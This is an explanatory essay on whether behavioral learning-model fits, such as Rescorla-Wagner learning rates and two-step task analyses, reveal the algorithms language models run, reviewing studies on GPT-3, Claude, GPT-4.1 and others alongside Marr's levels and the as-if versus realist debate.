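# Do behavioral model fits reveal the algorithms language models run?

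## Learning models, levels of description and the two-step task

A learning model, in psychology and neuroscience, is a short mathematical rule that predicts a person's or animal's choices from how earlier choices were rewarded. Researchers record a series of choices, find the numerical parameters that make the rule best predict them, and then interpret those parameters. A high learning rate, for example, indicates that a person reacts strongly to the latest outcome. In recent years researchers have applied the same procedure to large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The parameters can be estimated as easily as they can for people, but their meaning is less clear, because a rule can predict a system's choices without being the rule that the system runs.

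Most of these experiments use a slot-machine game, which researchers call a bandit task. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, had four language models choose between machines labeled with letters. Each prompt listed the outcomes so far, named the machines on offer and asked for an answer in a set format. After each answer in the learning phase, the experimenters added the new outcomes to the list and sent the updated prompt. *TextBandit* (2025) uses a simpler version in which the model can reply only "1" or "2". Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, replaced the machines with two planets that may or may not hold gold coins.

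Suppose a language model plays a hundred rounds of such a game, and a learning model with a learning rate of 0.2 predicts its choices well. That rate is realistic, since Wang and colleagues fitted group learning rates from 0.09 to 0.33 to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5. Does anything inside the language model change after each outcome by a fifth of the difference between the actual and expected outcome?

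Good prediction supports the descriptive claim that the fitted model summarizes the observed choices. Saying that the fit reveals the language model's algorithm is a mechanistic claim. It means that the language model represents the fitted model's variables internally and uses them as the equations describe. Published papers do not always distinguish the two claims. Hayes and colleagues presented their fits as an "interpretable, mechanistic account" of learning. Wang and colleagues also fitted their model to explain the choices "mechanistically", though they said elsewhere that cognitive tasks may reveal functional similarities without structural equivalence. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take a successful model.

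### Fitting a learning rule to choices

Both papers build on the Rescorla-Wagner model. It keeps one value for each machine, an estimate of what that machine pays. After each play it takes the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the value expected, and moves the value toward the reward by a fixed fraction of that error:

new V = V + α × (r − V)

Here V is the value, r is the reward and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the value of the unplayed machine does not change.

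A second equation, the softmax choice rule, turns values into choice probabilities. For two machines, A and B, it is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(A) − V(B))))

The inverse temperature, β, sets how strictly choices follow values. When β is zero, the two machines are equally likely to be chosen, and when β is high, the choice is almost always the machine with the higher value.

Two trials show how the equations work together. A starts with a value of 0.6 and B with 0.4, the learning rate is 0.2, and the inverse temperature β is 5. Multiplying the 0.2 gap between the values by β gives 1, which makes the probability of choosing A 0.73. The player picks A and wins nothing. The prediction error is −0.6, so A's value falls by 0.12 to 0.48. The gap shrinks to 0.08, and the probability of choosing A drops to 0.60. The player then picks B and wins 1, so B's value rises from 0.4 to 0.52, slightly above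 A's.

The likelihood of a sequence is the probability that the model assigns to the choices the player made. Here that is 0.73 × 0.40, or about 0.29, against 0.25 for a fair coin. A learning rate of 0.5 would have lowered the value of A to 0.30 after the loss, raised the probability of B to 0.62 and given a likelihood of about 0.46, so the faster rate fits these two trials better. Fitting a model means making this comparison across the whole range of parameters, usually over hundreds of trials. The calculation uses logarithms because the raw products become tiny.

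Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, formally state the fitting problem for a close relative of this model. The data are the choices and the rewards. The unknowns are the learning rate, a sensitivity to reward and the value of every option on every trial. The task is to find the unknowns that maximize the likelihood while obeying the update rule. The values are therefore estimated by the fit rather than measured. The problem is also not convex, so a search can settle on parameters that fit better than nearby ones but are not the best overall.

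A change in one parameter can also partly offset a change in the other. One outcome shifts the log-odds of choosing a machine by β × α × the prediction error, which in the first trial above is 5 × 0.2 × −0.6, or −0.6. Over a short run, a low learning rate with a high inverse temperature can therefore produce choices much like those from a high learning rate with a low inverse temperature. Longer runs help distinguish them because the learning rate also controls how quickly the influence of old outcomes fades.

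To choose between rival models, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

L is the best likelihood the model reaches, k is its number of parameters, and n is the number of choices. A lower BIC is better, and the first term penalizes extra parameters. With 100 choices, a coin-flip model with no parameters has a BIC of 138.6. The Rescorla-Wagner model has two parameters, which add a penalty of 9.2. It beats the coin-flip model once the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the actual choices exceeds about 0.524, only slightly above the coin-flip model's 0.5. A third parameter, such as a separate learning rate for bad news, lowers the BIC only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than a further 2.3.

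BIC ranks only the models a researcher includes, so the top-ranked model may still be a poor one. It also scores each model on the same choices used to fit it. If the fitted model also predicts choices in new conditions, such as different payoffs, that supports a functional claim, which is stronger than a descriptive claim but weaker than a claim about mechanism.

### Marr's three levels

The distinction between predicting choices and identifying the procedure behind them is much older than language models. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account in *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as an example.

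The computational level describes what problem a system solves, why, and what the ideal solution is. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it alone meets what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, splitting them into two piles does not change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses. A register might hold prices as decimal digits and add from the right, carrying when a column passes nine, or it might work in binary. The implementation level describes the hardware, which in the register is wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register on different hardware.

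The levels constrain each other only loosely. Marr wrote that even when the representation is fixed, "there are often several possible algorithms for carrying out the same process". For example, the total on a receipt shows that the cash register adds, but not which algorithm it uses.

A model's likelihood depends only on the probability it gives each choice after each history, so any two procedures that turn histories into the same probabilities get the same score. For example, two different programs can implement the Rescorla-Wagner model. Applying its update rule repeatedly makes a machine's value a weighted sum of its past rewards. At a learning rate of 0.2, the latest reward has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128, with whatever weight remains going to the starting value. (Zhu and colleagues write out this sum for their version, in which the values of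 unplayed options fade too.) One program could store two values and use prediction errors to adjust them after every play. Another could store no values and compute no prediction errors, instead reading the full list of outcomes before each choice and calculating the weighted sum from scratch. Both programs give the same choice probabilities after every possible history, so no amount of choice data can tell them apart.

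Behavior can still help identify algorithms. Marr held that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information, and he supported this with his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. It was mainly perceptual experiments that convinced them the brain does not use it, and such experiments also provided the best support for their second proposal. Choices can distinguish procedures that produce different choices after some histories, provided the experiment includes those histories. An ordinary slot-machine game with two steady payoff rates may never produce them.

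Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models and are fairly optimistic about what behavior can show at the algorithmic level. For example, models that process both images and text easily find an object that differs from the rest in one obvious feature, but when the target is a combination of features, such as a particular color and shape, their accuracy falls as distractors multiply. People under time pressure show a similar pattern, which psychologists interpret as a sign of processing many items at once. The inference works because serial processing would produce a different pattern of errors.

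Their treatment of the computational level raises a problem for slot-machine studies in particular. Designers explicitly set a language model the problem of predicting the next token, and this still affects its performance on tasks where it should not matter. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. So the claim that a language model maximizes reward when it picks slot machines is itself a hypothesis. The model might instead be continuing the text as a record of someone playing slot machines would usually continue.

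### The two-step task

Some experiments are designed so that different procedures lead to different choices. The best known is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed to separate two ways of learning from reward (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). Model-free learning values actions directly by the rewards that follow them, without representing what the actions lead to. Model-based planning works out where each action leads and what the outcomes there are worth.

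On each trial the player first chooses between two options, left and right. Left leads to a blue room on 70% of trials (a common transition) and to a green room on 30% (a rare one). Right does the reverse. In the room, the player chooses again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes a version in which they drift between 25% and 75%.

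The informative trials are the ones with a rare transition. Suppose the player goes left, unexpectedly lands in the green room and wins. A model-free learner credits going left and becomes more likely to do it again. A planner credits the green room and, since going right usually leads there, becomes more likely to go right.

A planner's value for a first choice is the sum, over the two rooms, of the chance of reaching the room times the value of the best option in it. To keep the arithmetic short, give each room a single machine, start every value at 0.5, and use a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 5. A win in the green room lifts its value to 0.6. The planner then values left at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right at 0.57. The simplest model-free learner just raises left to 0.6. The same sums for all four kinds of trial give these probabilities of repeating the first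 choice:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The standard test for these two patterns is a regression that predicts whether the player repeats the first choice from the previous trial. An effect of reward regardless of the transition points to model-free learning, while an interaction in which the effect of reward reverses after a rare transition points to planning. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found both effects. A hybrid model that took a weighted average of the two learners' values fitted the choices best, with a median weight of 61% on the model-free values.

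Researchers can infer little about a player's strategy from its total winnings. Kool and colleagues simulated players across a wide range of parameters and found essentially no relation between how much a player planned and how much reward it earned. Researchers therefore have to infer the strategy from the pattern of repeated choices, but Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that under certain conditions model-free strategies can produce choices that look like planning.

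The original study also suggests that a model can fit behavior well without sharing the structure of the mechanism behind it. The hybrid model that best fit the choices contains two separate learners, one model-free and one model-based. Daw and colleagues scanned their players' brains during the game and looked for the purely model-free prediction errors that the standard theory places in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain. They found a signal there that mixed model-free and model-based values, in proportions matching those that best explained the choices. They took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner, even though their best-fitting model contained one.

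### Language models as subjects

A human player has to remember what earlier rounds taught, but a language model in one of these games receives the whole record again as text before every choice. It could therefore be running the second program described above, which rereads everything and stores nothing. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, also stay fixed throughout the game. Hayes and colleagues describe this as in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt with no further training. The weights therefore cannot be what changes at a rate of 0.2, if anything does.

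Researchers can often read a language model's choice probabilities exactly, whereas they have to estimate a person's from many single choices. The final layer of the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how a softmax then turns those scores into next-token probabilities. If the allowed answers are "1" and "2", two numbers give the model's whole tendency on that trial. Because the network ends in a softmax whatever it has learned, choice probabilities of softmax form are not evidence for the Rescorla-Wagner model. Support for that model has to come from its more specific prediction that the difference between the two logits equals β times the difference between two learned values.

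Researchers can also examine the internal computations of open models, whose weights anyone can download. An activation is a number that some part of the network computes while processing an input, so, unlike a weight, it changes with the prompt. Each token has a list of activations, called the residual stream, that the network's components read from and add to in turn. At any layer, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the stream equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the components have added so far. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token. In models of this type, each position has access only to itself and the text before it. Only the last position can draw on the entire record of play, so it is the natural place to look for a value that guides the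 next choice.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, plus a constant, that researchers train to estimate a quantity such as the fitted value of machine A. Training searches for a direction in the residual stream along which that value increases, which is close to how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a linear feature.

None of this is possible with closed models, and Ku and colleagues compare researchers who study them to psychologists before modern neuroscience. They point out that even in open models, finding a pattern in the activations does not establish that it helps cause the behavior. Establishing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change the network's internal activity and see how its output changes. In the slot-machine example, after the loss in the first trial, A's value was 0.48, B's was 0.40 and the probability of choosing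 A was 0.60. If the network uses such a value, raising A's value back to 0.60 should return the probability of choosing A to 0.73. Even then, the researcher would not know whether the network had computed a prediction error or recalculated the value from the list of outcomes.

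## What fits to language models' choices have reported

Researchers who fit learning models to language models' choices have mostly worked with closed models, so their only evidence was the choices themselves. They differ in how much they concluded from those choices and how many other explanations they tested.

### Planning in the two-step task

One of the first results concerned planning. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the two-step task to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. In their version, the player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, usually reaches the chosen planet, and then trades with one of two aliens for treasure or junk. They ran 200 games of 20 rounds each and counted how often GPT-3 repeated its choice of spaceship.

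After a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to take the same spaceship again if the transition had led to treasure (t = −6.16) and more likely if it had led to junk, though the second effect was weaker (t = 2.33). Both effects match the planner's pattern, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 "relies on a deliberate model-based approach". They measured repetition rates but did not fit a learning model to the choices. They also noted that their conclusion conflicted with another of their results. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of deliberation used by psychologists, GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions.

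The wording of the task allows a simpler explanation, because each spaceship has the name of the planet it usually reaches. Suppose GPT-3 just named the planet where it last found treasure and avoided the planet where it last found junk. If it took ship Y, landed on X and found treasure, it would answer X, which counts as a switch. If it found junk there instead, it would answer Y, which counts as a repeat. GPT-3 would then show the planner's pattern without working out where either ship leads. Binz and Schulz compared GPT-3 with simulated model-free and model-based learners, but not with such a rule. Giving the ships names unrelated to the planets would test this explanation.

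In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) used the same game as one of seven tests in a benchmark of 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2. Their score for "model-basedness" is the interaction coefficient from the standard regression. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person. The stated aim was to understand "the inner workings of their behaviors", but the score is a statistic calculated from the models' choices.

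Coda-Forno and colleagues also suggested that planning emerges in high-performing models, because the proprietary models that could solve the two-step task had high model-basedness scores. But they note that planning brings no extra reward in this version of the game either. It therefore cannot explain why those models did better. Perhaps weaker models play erratically, which would lower their rewards and obscure any pattern in their choices.

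The benchmark also includes a learning rate, which Coda-Forno and colleagues estimated from ten runs of a slot-machine game per model. A fit produces a learning rate for any sequence of choices, even those of a model that ignores rewards. They did not compare their fit with that of any rule that lacks a learning rate.

### Separate learning rates for good and bad news

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) compared two learning models in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They tested Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, at temperature 0, where a language model always gives its most probable answer. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each. Every machine paid either 0.5 dollars or nothing, with a win probability of 25% or 75%. In each of 50 runs, Claude visited every casino 24 times in random order, making 96 choices in total.

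The researchers fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model with one learning rate and then with two, one for positive and one for negative prediction errors. The average rates were 0.87 for positive errors and 0.10 for negative ones, so outcomes that were better than expected changed the fitted values far more than outcomes that were worse. The average posterior probability of the two-rate model, calculated from BIC, was 0.93. In a single run, a probability of 0.93 would make the two-rate model about 13 times as probable as the one-rate model. To reach that after the penalty for its extra parameter, the two-rate model would have to give the actual choices probabilities about 1.05 times as high, on average, as the one-rate model gives them. This is good evidence for two rates over one, but calculating the 0.93 requires assuming that one of these two models is correct.

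From these fits, Schubert and colleagues concluded that in-context learning "implements an asymmetric updating rule". Later in the paper they acknowledged that some other process might produce the pattern, but added that experiments on people had not yet supported such alternatives.

The fit started every machine at the average reward, which is 0.25 when the payoffs are 0.5 and 0. If a player tries one machine and wins, the prediction error is 0.25, and adding 0.87 of that raises the machine's value to 0.4675. Each loss then removes a tenth of the value, leaving 0.276 after five losses and 0.248 after six, just below the untried machine's 0.25. A greedy learner, which always picks the machine with the higher value, therefore switches only after six losses in a row.

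A player with a simpler rule makes the same choices here. After a win, it stays with the machine until six losses in a row. This player counts losses, but it stores no value, computes no prediction error and has no learning rate.

The two players differ after other histories. After two wins in a row, the learner's value rises to 0.496 and takes seven losses to fall below 0.25, while the counting player still leaves after six. But the game rarely produces such histories. After two wins on a machine that pays 75% of the time, the chance that the next six plays all lose is 1 in 4,096. On a machine that pays 25% of the time, the chance of two wins followed by six losses is about 1%.

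The figure of 0.87 is also less precise than it looks, because any positive learning rate from 0.70 to 0.88 would make the greedy learner in this example switch after exactly six losses. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in another slot-machine task, where fits could recover a Rescorla-Wagner learning rate only if it was relatively small.

Schubert and colleagues' comparison left out at least two plausible explanations. The first is a habit of repeating choices, which would keep a player on a losing machine just as a low negative learning rate would. Binz and Schulz had already seen GPT-3 favor, without good reason, options that appeared more often in its prompt. They attributed this partly to its training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

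The second is a learning rate that falls over time. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, showed that a learner using Bayesian inference, which treats wins and losses alike, still appears biased toward good news when researchers fit it with two constant learning rates. If a Bayesian learner starts with no opinion about how often a machine wins, its estimate of the win rate is (wins + 1) / (plays + 2). The first outcome therefore moves the estimate by a third of the prediction error, the second by a quarter and the third by a fifth. After one win, two losses take the estimate below 0.5, the estimate for an untried machine. After seven wins in ten plays, it takes five losses in a row. As its evidence accumulates, the learner switches less than one with a constant rate would, and in the two-rate model this looks like neglect of bad news.

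Schubert and colleagues ran two further games, and the results support the descriptive claim. When Claude also saw what the other machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, so bad news about it counted more than good news. When the prompt said that someone else had made some of the plays, a single learning rate was enough to fit those plays. Small networks that they trained on these games showed the same patterns. But a habit of repeating its own choices could explain both of Claude's results. A player with this habit will seem to discount good news about the machine it didn't choose, and the habit doesn't apply to plays made by someone else.

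The fitted learning rates also changed between games. For Claude's own choices in the game with another player, they were 0.35 and 0.08. The payoffs, the prompt and the number of casinos also differed, so the change does not show that either fit was wrong. But 0.87 describes Claude 1.3 in only one game and would be a poor prediction of its learning rate in another.

### Rigid choices and a capped parameter

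Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 is larger, with 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. In one version of the game, both planets had gold on 25% of visits. In the second, one planet had gold on 75% of visits and the other on 25%. The researchers ran both versions at four settings for the randomness of the answers.

With equal planets and the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of losses. In at least 95% of their runs, they chose the same planet on 80 or more of the 100 trials. Wang and colleagues then fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model hierarchically, estimating each run's parameters together with the group averages. The group learning rates were 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets and 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The inverse temperature was almost exactly 5 in every condition except Gemini's most random setting with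 unequal planets, where it was 0.93. The researchers concluded that the language models "learn slowly and choose deterministically" and that this strategy persists when the randomness settings change.

The inverse temperature was close to 5 because Wang and colleagues capped it there. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, as their reward totals suggest. A planet that pays a quarter of the time then has a value of around 0.25, and a planet never visited stays at its starting value of 0. At an inverse temperature of 5, the probability of staying is about 0.78. DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 97% of losses, which would take an inverse temperature of about 14. So the fitted model has trouble reproducing the high rate of staying after losses that it is supposed to explain. The cap can also distort the estimate of the other parameter, because the two partly offset each other.

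Wang and colleagues first say that the values near 5 reflect "genuine over-determinism". They are less sure in their closing section, where they suggest that a model with a term for repeating choices might show whether the result is real or comes from using the wrong model. They did not fit that model or any other alternative.

Their starting value of zero also produces some of the stubbornness. Once a planet has given a reward, losses shrink its value toward zero but never below it, so the fitted model never values an untried planet more highly, whatever the learning rate. In Schubert and colleagues' fits, which started at the average reward, six losses were enough for an untried planet to have the higher value. The learning rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

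### Gambling and strategy games

The meaning of a "learning rate" can change from one behavioral model to another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with 120 people in the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money over time. All five language models outperformed the people and had higher fitted learning rates. In the behavioral model used for the fits, the learning rate multiplies the old value before the latest outcome is added, so a high rate means slow forgetting, almost the opposite of its meaning in the Rescorla-Wagner model. Li and colleagues correctly interpreted the higher rates as a stronger reliance on past outcomes.

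The researchers went further, saying the parameters pointed to "fundamental differences in underlying cognitive processes". But the game's heavier demands on human memory could be enough to explain the result.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the clearest warning about fit in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In their main game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computerized employer decides whether to inspect. They fitted four models. The reinforcement-learning model learns the value of each action from its payoffs. Fictitious play predicts the employer's next choice from its past choices. Influence play also accounts for how the employer reacts to the player. The fourth model does not learn.

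After choosing the model that best predicted each group's choices, they let it play the game by itself and compared its behavior with the original:

| Player | Best-fitting model | Worked: actual | Worked: simulated | Switched: actual | Switched: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
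| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |

DeepSeek almost always shirked, but the behavioral model that best predicted its choices worked two-thirds of the time when simulated. By the reported score, the model gave DeepSeek's actual choices an average probability of about 0.95. It could score this well because it predicted one choice at a time, using DeepSeek's real choices up to that point. If a player nearly always repeats its last choice, a model that predicts repetition will do well. In the simulation, the model had to continue from its own choices, and it gradually drifted toward working.

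DeepSeek switched less than once per game on average, so its choices contained very little information about learning. A model with only a tendency to repeat the last choice might have predicted them just as well, but it was not among the four behavioral models. When the language models were prompted to predict the employer's move first, behavioral models that track the employer fitted best and mostly reproduced the behavior.

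Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. After a penalty for complexity, the best-fitting model was one in which the player reasons about what the opponent will do. A more complex model, in which the player also has changing beliefs about the opponent's sophistication, fit the choices equally well before the penalty. Sohail and colleagues used this second model to estimate GPT-5's beliefs on each trial because the first could not provide those estimates. GPT-5's choices therefore did not establish that it had these beliefs. The paper reports "computational signatures of mentalizing", meaning reasoning about others' beliefs, but says that a mechanistic explanation is impossible for closed models.

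Searching for models automatically is one way to avoid leaving out a good rival. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises programs to improve their score. They collected 90,000 rock-paper-scissors choices from each of four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and searched for programs that predicted them. The resulting programs predicted the choices better than a hand-designed learning model on every dataset, and at least as well as a neural network trained for the same task.

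Many programs predicted choices about equally well, so Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues studied the simplest one that scored close to the best. For every player, this program learned the values of moves and predicted the opponent's moves. The program for humans tracked only how often the opponent made each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro used a 9-entry table to track how the opponent's next move depended on an earlier one, and the program for GPT-5.1 used a 27-entry table. They suggested that these larger tables explain why the two language models won more often than people.

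The fits do not determine the size of the table precisely. The programs fitted to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models each predicted the other two models' choices nearly as well as those of the model they were fitted to, with gaps of at most 0.017 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.333. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues call their programs hypotheses about how the models decide, and propose checking whether anything inside language models corresponds to them.

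## Useful summary or real mechanism

Economists and psychologists were arguing about how literally to take a successful model long before language models existed.

### The as-if view

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defense of the loose reading in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. For example, the leaves on a tree grow roughly as if each one sought the most sunlight and knew enough physics to find it. Leaves know no physics, but the hypothesis still predicts where the foliage will be dense. In a passage quoted by the economics site Evonomics, Friedman also describes an expert billiard player who shoots as if calculating each ball's path from formulas. Real players don't do these calculations, but they wouldn't be experts unless they could somehow reach much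 the same result.

On this reading, the Rescorla-Wagner model is an as-if explanation. The language model chooses as though it moved a stored value a fifth of the way toward each reward, whether or not it does.

For Friedman, a statement of where such a model works is part of the hypothesis, and experience may force a revision. The textbook formula for falling bodies, for example, works for a ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather or for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, reads the essay as a form of causal realism, although Friedman is often taken to have been indifferent to mechanisms.

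Psychology's version of the as-if view grew out of rational analysis, a method John Anderson proposed in 1990. The researcher specifies a person's goals and environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the optimal behavior and compares it with the data. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued that people need only algorithms that work and don't have to calculate the optimum themselves, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics.

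Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, objected that many of these optimal functions are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can compute such a function for every input in a realistic time. They went through five things that "as if" might mean and found that none removes the problem:

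- The behavior might come from a physical process that isn't computation, but no known physical system escapes the limit.
- The computation might be unconscious or implicit, but the limit covers every algorithm, conscious or not.
- Evolution or development might have worked out the answers in advance, but people deal with an unlimited variety of new inputs.
- People might use a heuristic, but a heuristic gives different answers on some inputs. On those inputs, evidence for the heuristic is evidence against the optimal function.
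- People might approximate the optimum, but for many of these functions a good approximation is just as hard to compute.

This objection does not apply to the Rescorla-Wagner model, since each update takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. It matters for broader claims, such as that a language model plans optimally in any environment. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, produces each token in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the prompt, so the limit applies to any answer it gives in one step. Appealing to the model's long training does little to overcome the objection. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* concludes that theories crediting evolution with making thought tractable only move the problem to evolution.

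Van Rooij and colleagues accepted one reading of "as if". A system may compute a simpler function that matches the optimal one on all the inputs it normally receives. Outside that range, the two functions must differ on infinitely many inputs.

### Strong equivalence and the middle position

Realists want a model to describe the process that produces the behavior. Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) set the standard that many of them use. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), Richardson, Varlet and colleagues match weak equivalence to Marr's computational level and strong equivalence to the algorithmic level.

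The two Rescorla-Wagner programs described earlier are weakly but not strongly equivalent. A realist who says that a language model learns by prediction errors claims that it works like the program that stores values, not the one that recalculates them from the list of outcomes.

A middle position requires less than strong equivalence but more than good prediction. Under this view, a higher-level description is real if its variables correspond to states inside the system and it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those states. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. No single molecule has a temperature, but heating the gas in a sealed tank raises its pressure by a predictable amount.

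*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that the usual evidence about human thought cannot favor one computational model over another unless the models' states correlate with types of brain states. Research on mental procedures therefore has to go together with research on the brain. The same argument gives a reason to study the activations of open language models, which take the place of brain states.

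The middle position also lets researchers accept part of a model. Both Rescorla-Wagner programs compute a value for machine A before choosing, and raising that value would make either program choose A more often. Only the program that stores values has an internal state that corresponds to a prediction error. An experiment could therefore confirm the values without settling whether the learning rule is used.

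### Forecasting with a fitted learning rate

Suppose researchers fit the Rescorla-Wagner model to short games, in which a language model plays each machine about six times, and get a learning rate of 0.2. They use the fitted model to forecast a longer game in which machine A wins 15 of its first 20 plays and then stops paying. The fitted model assumes that every machine starts at a value of 0.5 and that the player always picks the machine with the highest value. If A's value is 0.75 when the payments stop, two losses lower it to 0.48, below the 0.5 of an untried machine, so the researchers forecast a switch.

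But perhaps the language model estimates win rates like the Bayesian learner in Godara's study, as (wins + 1) / (plays + 2). Each of the first six outcomes on a machine then moves the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error. That fraction falls from 1/3 to 1/8 and averages 0.20, so a constant learning rate of about 0.2 could fit the short games well. After 15 wins in 20 plays, though, the estimate is 0.73, and it takes 11 losses in a row to bring it below 0.5.

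On the as-if view, 0.2 is still a good summary of the short games, and the long game, like the feather, is a case the formula doesn't cover. That view is consistent, but the researchers learned that the formula didn't cover the long game only when their forecast failed.

A realist would say that the fit never identified the procedure, because if the language model had really been running the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the forecast would have been about right. That argument assumes that the learning rate stayed the same, but the rates that Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude's own choices changed from one game to another. Even a correct account of the procedure can give bad forecasts if the system adjusts its parameters to the task.

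Under the middle position, researchers might get an early warning. After 20 plays, a new outcome moves the Bayesian estimate by 1/23 of the prediction error rather than a fifth. If researchers could read the estimate from the network's activations, they would see these small steps before machine A stopped paying.

Two programs that agree on every history in the original game can still make different choices when the prompt's format changes. For example, a prompt might number the rounds but list them out of order. One program updates a machine's value line by line as it reads, while the other uses the round numbers to work out how much weight each outcome should get. Machine A lost in rounds 1 and 2 and won in round 3, but the prompt lists round 3 first. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting value of 0.5, the first program values A at 0.384 and the second values it at 0.456. If machine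 B is worth 0.42, the first program chooses B and the second chooses A. Researchers could not have known which choice to forecast from the original game alone, however much data they collected.

Researchers need some reason to expect an as-if model to keep matching behavior outside the data it was fitted to. In Friedman's examples, sunlight helps leaves grow, and billiard players who keep missing do not become experts, so the hypotheses should also hold for a new tree or a new table. Nothing comparable is known to keep a language model's behavior consistent with a learning rate of 0.2. Its training rewarded it for predicting text, and later for giving answers that people or automatic graders preferred. Without such a reason, researchers have only the as-if model's record of successful forecasts, which supports further forecasts only in similar conditions.

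Failed forecasts can also be useful. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) suggests that scientists build models of optimal behavior partly to find where people systematically depart from them, since the departures can reveal unknown features of the mind, such as limited resources. Similarly, if a player takes 11 losses to switch instead of the predicted two, researchers have a reason to test for a learning rate that falls with experience.

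### The dispute over language models

In 2025 and 2026, much of this debate concerned language models as models of people. Here the human is the system to be explained, but the inference from matching choices to a shared procedure is the same. The main example was Centaur, a version of the language model Llama that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted people's choices better than specialized models did.

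Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replied that Centaur leads toward a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition", because it proposes no cognitive mechanisms. A real theory rules out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could be trained to reproduce that pattern or almost any other. They also asked what anyone would learn if Centaur predicted badly. The cause might be the training data, the fine-tuning method, the architecture or any of 70 billion parameters, so the failure wouldn't refute any claim about the mind.

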